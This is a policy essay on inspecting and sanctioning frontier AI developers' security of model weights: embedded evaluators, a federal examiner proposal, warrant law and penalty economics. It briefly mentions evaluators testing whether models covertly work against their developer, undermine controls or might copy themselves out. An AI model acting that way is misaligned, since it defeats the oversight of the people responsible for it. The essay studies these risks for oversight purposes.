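None of these bodies combines the skill, staff, legal power and independence that the job needs. Congress could give one regulator, possibly a new one, the legal power and let it borrow mock attackers from the NSA and the energy laboratories, with DCSA handling the vetting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department: the revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER Act seems to have dropped the July version's ban on separate state audits.

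### The assessors already inside

Two developers have begun to give outsiders access without a law requiring it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The six team members have company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

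Two days before these terms were announced, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR appears more financially independent than many auditors. In Illinois, the developer will pay the auditor, whereas METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although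 developers have given it access and free use of their models.

Security is at most a marginal part of METR's job. In the pledge Gyges quotes, Amodei says evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic's security measures are arguably safety practices, so METR might be entitled to ask about them. But the expertise Anthropic emphasises for evaluators is assessing what models can do and recognising when a model distorts a test, which takes different skills from breaking into a network.

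OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and how well its monitoring works |
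| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Depending on the task, the assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

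Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence for the report's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so, which at least lets them see where evidence is missing.

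Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four tasks tests whether an outsider could steal the weights. The closest is Apollo's check on whether models have tried to undermine controls during use by OpenAI's staff, which is relevant to the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company.

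Adding theft to arrangements like these would not be difficult. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators start with a developer's safety claim and try to verify or falsify it. A developer could claim that ten professionals with €1 million and several months could not copy its weights, and a security firm could then try to copy them.

A White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to engage external safety auditors. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.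 The hiring follows a voluntary accord. An auditor who monitors model safety need not examine the data centre's physical security, so the January standards will matter more for weight security than the number of auditors.

Every assessor with this kind of access is also a new insider whom a spy could recruit or impersonate. Bank regulators have faced the same difficulty. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had read its officials' emails, including sensitive material on banks' condition. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the banking agencies would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data, use alternatives such as on-site reviews, and notify banks of compromises within 72 hours. AI inspectors should do the same from the start, because a list of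 the weaknesses in a developer's defences is almost as useful to a thief as a password.

### A proposal for federal examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in November, would make embedded inspection a government job. The Washington Sun hosts the document, which lists no author or sponsor. It is separate from the principles that Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in October, which also include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

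Under the November proposal, NIST, the energy laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them, which looks too short if the Institute for Security and Technology is right about how long the testing methods will take.

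The proposal bases its scale on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on laboratory biosafety levels. Both deal mainly with accidents. Nuclear hazard categories reflect how far the harm from a release could spread, and biosafety levels are mainly about protecting staff and neighbours from germs. To prevent theft, the Energy Department uses a separate scale, which ranks nuclear material by its quantity and by how easily a thief could turn it into a weapon. That scale would be a better model for protecting weights, because it is based on what a thief could do with the stolen material.

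The document also does not specify which attackers the safeguards must stop from stealing a model. A hazard level measures possible harm, so somebody would still have to decide this. The agencies could assign an attacker class to each level. For instance, a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon might need to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, while one that could speed up a hostile state's weapons research would need to withstand that state.

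The examiners are the stronger half of the plan. A dedicated federal team would work inside each company developing the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models. The team would review safeguards while a model was being built, and its remit would explicitly include protection from theft. This goes further than METR's or Apollo's current work, and it would cover models that a company never released.

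Inspectors on long postings risk coming to see things as their hosts do, so the NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant.

The proposal compares its examiners to those at large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. But a bank has a charter, a nuclear plant has a licence and a weapons maker has a contract, and each gives the government a basis for placing examiners there. A frontier developer may have none of these, and the proposal does not suggest another basis. It describes penalties for concealing or misrepresenting risks, chiefly in defence work, but does not say what would happen to a company that failed an examination without doing either.

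### Could inspectors enter without a warrant?

Congress could give inspectors a right of entry by statute, but the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant or the owner's consent to enter a plumbing and electrical business, even though a statute authorized them to enter without either.

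The Court also made the warrant easy to get. Inspectors do not need to suspect a violation if they can show a judge that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as a yearly visit to every developer above a certain size. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise. A regulator with perhaps a dozen companies to inspect could manage this without much trouble.

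Inspectors need no warrant in a "closely regulated" industry, where owners can expect little privacy. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it refused to add hotels, which had to show police their guest registers on demand. The majority thought hotels posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and that ordinary licensing and hygiene rules did not amount to close regulation.

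As the law stood in December 2026, a court would probably not treat frontier AI as a closely regulated industry. It is more dangerous than the hotel industry but probably less regulated. The state laws mostly require documents and reports, and no federal statute regulates in detail how a developer trains or stores its models.

A new statute could change that, because an industry does not need a long history of regulation to qualify. When the Court upheld surprise inspections of mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it said that a test based only on age would produce absurd results for new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power. Of the current federal proposals, Schiff's MONITOR Act would best support the argument that AI qualifies, since Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing a model.

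Even then, *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires the government to show that searches without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search. Necessity would be hard to prove for much of an AI inspection. Stolen car parts, the concern in *Burger*, can disappear from a scrapyard overnight, but a developer could not rebuild its data centre before inspectors obtained a warrant. The case for searching without one is stronger for logs and access permissions, which a developer could quickly delete or change.

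Consent is a simpler basis for inspection. Nuclear operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licences, and defence contractors accept them in their contracts. Congress could make consent a condition of benefits that AI developers want, such as federal sales or permission to export chips, though a court might object if the inspection had little to do with the benefit.

Hiring private inspectors might not avoid the constitutional problem. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. If the law compels an IVO to search a developer and pass the results to officials, a court might treat the IVO as a government agent.

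Mock attacks raise further difficulties. An ordinary inspection warrant lets officials look around but does not clearly let them break into a developer's network. A government team inside the network might also see customers' private conversations without their consent. Private testers commit a federal crime if they enter a computer system without authorisation, so they can attack only what the developer allows. A reluctant developer could authorise an attack on just its best-defended server. A statute that relied on mock attacks would therefore have to require developers to authorise a full test. It would also have to keep customer data out of the test and specify who could stop it if something went wrong.

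## Which sanctions would change a developer's decision

An inspector's report will change little if the developer can ignore it without losing much. The loss a developer expects from a sanction depends on the size of the penalty and on how likely officials are to discover the weakness and act on it.

### What each sanction does, and when

Police cannot undo the theft of model weights by returning them, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Finding and deleting one copy does not prove that there are no others, because the thief could redistribute the model at scale (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a thief also escapes the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful. Fining the developer afterwards neither recovers the weights nor puts the thief under those pressures, though it can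 still warn other companies.

| Sanction | When it can apply | Cost to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Before or after a theft, depending on the law | Money | Rich companies may prefer to pay |
| Corrective order from a regulator | Before | The repair | Needs a further penalty for disobedience |
| Court injunction | Before | The repair, and punishment for contempt if it disobeys | Officials must first win in court |
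| Suspension of deployment | Before | Lost sales | Customers suffer, and the weights stay where they are |
| Suspension of training | Before | Lost time against competitors | Existing weights stay exposed |
| Loss of government contracts | Before | Federal sales, and perhaps other customers | The developer can give up the business |
| Loss of export or computing access | Before | Foreign sales, or the means to train | Affects some developers much more than others |
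| Public disclosure | Before or after | Reputation and share price | Details may help attackers |
| Civil liability | Mostly after someone is harmed | Damages | Causation is hard to prove |
| Personal liability | Before or after | An executive's money, career or liberty | May put people off security jobs |

### What a higher security level costs

There appears to be no published estimate of the cost of reaching SL4. The closest for SL5 is Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale data centres, but large AI data centres are very expensive anyway, so the figure does not show how much would be spent on security.

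The think tank IFP says the work would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and day-to-day security operations, and that a leading developer's software can run to billions of lines of code. Some companies may have more work left than others. The speaker in *Security* guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

Slower research may be a bigger burden on a developer than the price of the equipment. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that sophisticated states will always get in, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage considers this view reasonable but disagrees, and thinks model weights are a good thing to focus on protecting. A duty to protect only weights should be less of a burden than one that covers every research idea.

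Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If SL4 cost $1 billion a year, including lost productivity, it would add about 1.4% to that $70 billion. The $1 billion is an assumption, and the real cost could be several times higher or lower.

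### A worked example

Suppose the law requires SL4, and a developer with Anthropic's revenue is considering whether to put off the work for a year. Delay saves it $1 billion. There is a 25% chance that officials find out and impose the maximum penalty. Looking only at the money, the developer will delay if

*chance of punishment × penalty < money saved by delay*

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day. AP puts revenue for the first nine months at $33.2 billion. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion.

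| Penalty | Cost if punished | Expected cost at 25% | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | $91 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| 3% of annual revenue, the EU maximum | $1.5 billion | $377 million | 66% |
| 90-day suspension of models that earn a quarter of revenue | $4.2 billion | $1.04 billion | 24% |
| 90-day suspension of all sales | $16.6 billion | $4.2 billion | 6% |

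The daily fine is far too small to make this developer pay for SL4, but it would still be a good reason to fix cheaper problems. If encrypting every copy of the weights cost $20 million, an expected fine of $91 million would make delay more expensive than doing the work.

The percentage fine grows with the company's revenue, but with a lag, because the EU calculates it from the previous financial year. Anthropic's filings imply that the company took in very roughly $4 billion to $7 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine in December 2026 would be about $120 million to $210 million. In January 2027, when the calculation would use 2026 revenue, the maximum for the same weakness could be $1.5 billion.

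The suspension figures are less certain. A suspended company saves some computing costs, so lost revenue overstates the immediate damage, but some customers may never come back. The 25% chance is also probably too high for a complete suspension, because officials will hesitate to cut off a product that hundreds of millions of people use. At a 5% chance, even losing all sales for 90 days has an expected cost of only $830 million, which makes delay the more profitable choice again.

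The developer also has its own reasons to prevent theft. RAND warns that leaked algorithmic insights could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build, and leaked weights could do the same. If SL4 cut the yearly chance of a theft by five percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the protection would be worth $500 million to the company. The law would need to supply only the other $500 million of incentive. The EU fine would then be enough to change the decision at a 33% chance of punishment instead of 66%.

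### Fines work better after an order

A delay that saves $1 billion a year saves about $2.7 million a day. If the developer has a 25% chance of being punished, a daily fine would have to be about $11 million to offset that saving. But if a regulator has already found the weakness, ordered a repair and arranged to come back, a developer that does nothing is almost certain to be caught, so a fine of $3 million a day would be enough.

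The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets penalties of $1 million a day for ordinary violations and $10 million for breaking an emergency order. In this example, the lower penalty would not be enough to change the developer's decision even after an order, while the higher one would be more than enough. Congress should therefore back the November revision's corrective orders with a penalty closer to the higher figure, or with one set as a share of revenue.

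An order also makes the developer spend money on security itself. In 2024 the mobile company T-Mobile settled a federal investigation into several data breaches by paying a $15.75 million penalty and agreeing to spend the same amount on cybersecurity. Large payments do not guarantee quick results, however. In 2022 T-Mobile had agreed to pay $350 million to customers and spend another $150 million on security, and within months hackers took data on 37 million accounts.

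### Suspension

The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic are the best recent evidence of how a developer responds to losing its leading products. A government official blamed the restrictions on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow way of bypassing the model's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

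Anthropic disagreed with the order but still made changes, all within 18 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also added a filter that more often flags harmless coding requests, which made the product somewhat worse for customers.

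This is one case, and it concerned misuse by customers. Nobody has tested whether a suspension would make a developer rebuild its data centres, which would take much longer than adding a filter. The *International AI Safety Report* says that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. A developer that had made no preparations might therefore stay suspended until it went out of business, so officials would be reluctant to suspend it.

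A threat to suspend a developer's models would be more credible if the developer had already prepared to improve its security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to let American developers reach Security Level 5 (SL5) within three to six months of deciding to do so. If a developer had the designs and buildings ready, officials could suspend its models until it reached SL5 without destroying the company. The possibility of suspension would also give developers a strong reason to prepare early.

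Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on training would let a developer keep its revenue and move some computing power to serving customers. Anthropic might save money at first, because it has been buying expensive short-term computing. The main harm would be falling behind competitors, which a developer may fear more than a fine. A ban on new, larger training runs is therefore a useful intermediate step. It would stop the developer from creating more valuable weights until it could guard them, though it would not protect the existing ones.

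Banking offers a precedent. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk controls. Customers could still use the bank, so the Fed could keep the cap in place, which it did until June 2025. Seven years would be far too long for AI, but a regulator can maintain a restriction on growth more easily than a complete shutdown.

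The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have some of the right features. Under the U.S. House text, an order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. The developer can apply for release and must get an answer within 14 days. These terms would also suit an order about weak security, if Congress let officials issue one before catastrophe was imminent.

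### Evidence from other industries

There is little direct evidence on whether fining companies for data breaches improves their security. Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, and the ones that regulators fine differ from the rest in other ways. Studies of disclosure and workplace safety provide indirect evidence, but none of them deals with foreign spies.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 to compare US states as they adopted laws requiring companies to tell customers about breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Some of that modest effect may have come from customers who checked their accounts after a warning. Customers have no similar way to limit the harm from stolen model weights, so notification alone would probably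 achieve less for AI.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) examined how long healthcare organisations went without a security failure. Those that invested before a failure did better than those that invested afterwards, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the spending. This supports the worry about box-ticking, but it does not show that removing the pressure would help, since some organisations might then spend nothing.

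Penalties look more effective in workplace safety. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) linked inspections of Pennsylvania factories to injury claims. Inspections that led to penalties cut injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years, while those without penalties had no detectable effect. But the study found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. Frontier developers are much larger than that, and workplace fines are small, so this fits the worked example's conclusion that a fine has to be large relative to the company.

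Publicity can multiply the effect of a small fine. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied the press releases that the federal workplace safety agency issued when a penalty exceeded a set amount. He compared cases just above and below the cut-off and found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces by the same amount as 210 extra inspections, because other employers wanted to avoid similar publicity. AI developers might react similarly, particularly those that sell to banks and hospitals. A regulator could announce that a company had failed an SL4 test but keep the method of attack secret until the company had fixed the problem.

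### Lawsuits and executives

Civil liability could in theory make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but a victim would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model, that the model made a difference and that careless security allowed the theft. An intelligence service would try to hide all three. Even a successful claim could recover no more than the company had. Anthropic held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, well short of the cost of the $500 billion catastrophe imagined earlier.

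Insurers often press their customers to take precautions, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. That may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, but the main penalty for careless work would then be the loss of a licence.

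Personal liability is harder for a rich company to absorb, but it could fall on the head of security, who may have asked for better defences and been refused the money. It would be fairer to put the duty on the chief executive as well. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the RAISE Act, already requires the highest-ranking executive and the security chief at banks and insurers to sign an annual statement about compliance with its cybersecurity rules. If an AI developer's chief executive had to sign a statement on the result of the latest mock attack, they would at least have to read the result.

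### Should a developer pay for being robbed?

Fining a company when a foreign intelligence service steals its weights can discourage it from reporting the theft. Suppose the fine were $1.5 billion for every theft, plus $1 million for each day the report was late. A company that reported immediately would pay $1.5 billion. One that hid the theft for a year would pay almost $1.9 billion if officials found out and nothing if they did not, so hiding it would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 80%. A spy who copies a model and uses it quietly leaves little evidence for officials to find. The company might even keep fewer logs to avoid learning of a theft.

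The best sanctions punish poor preparation rather than the theft itself. A developer would break the law if it left a copy unencrypted, skipped a mock attack or missed the deadline for reaching SL4, whether or not anyone stole anything. If it had met all its duties and a stronger attacker still got in, it would owe no fine. Officials would also not have to prove who the thief was, which can take months and may never be possible. The FRONTIER Act mostly works this way, since a theft must be reported but is not itself a violation.

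Even then, a developer that knows it neglected its defences will worry that a report will bring in investigators. Congress could reduce the fine for anyone who reports promptly, but keep the power to order repairs. US aviation has had a similar arrangement for decades. The regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

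Developers should face much heavier penalties for concealment than for having a security weakness or suffering a theft. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by covering up a data breach. An executive has good reason to report a theft if they expect leniency for reporting it and prosecution for hiding it.
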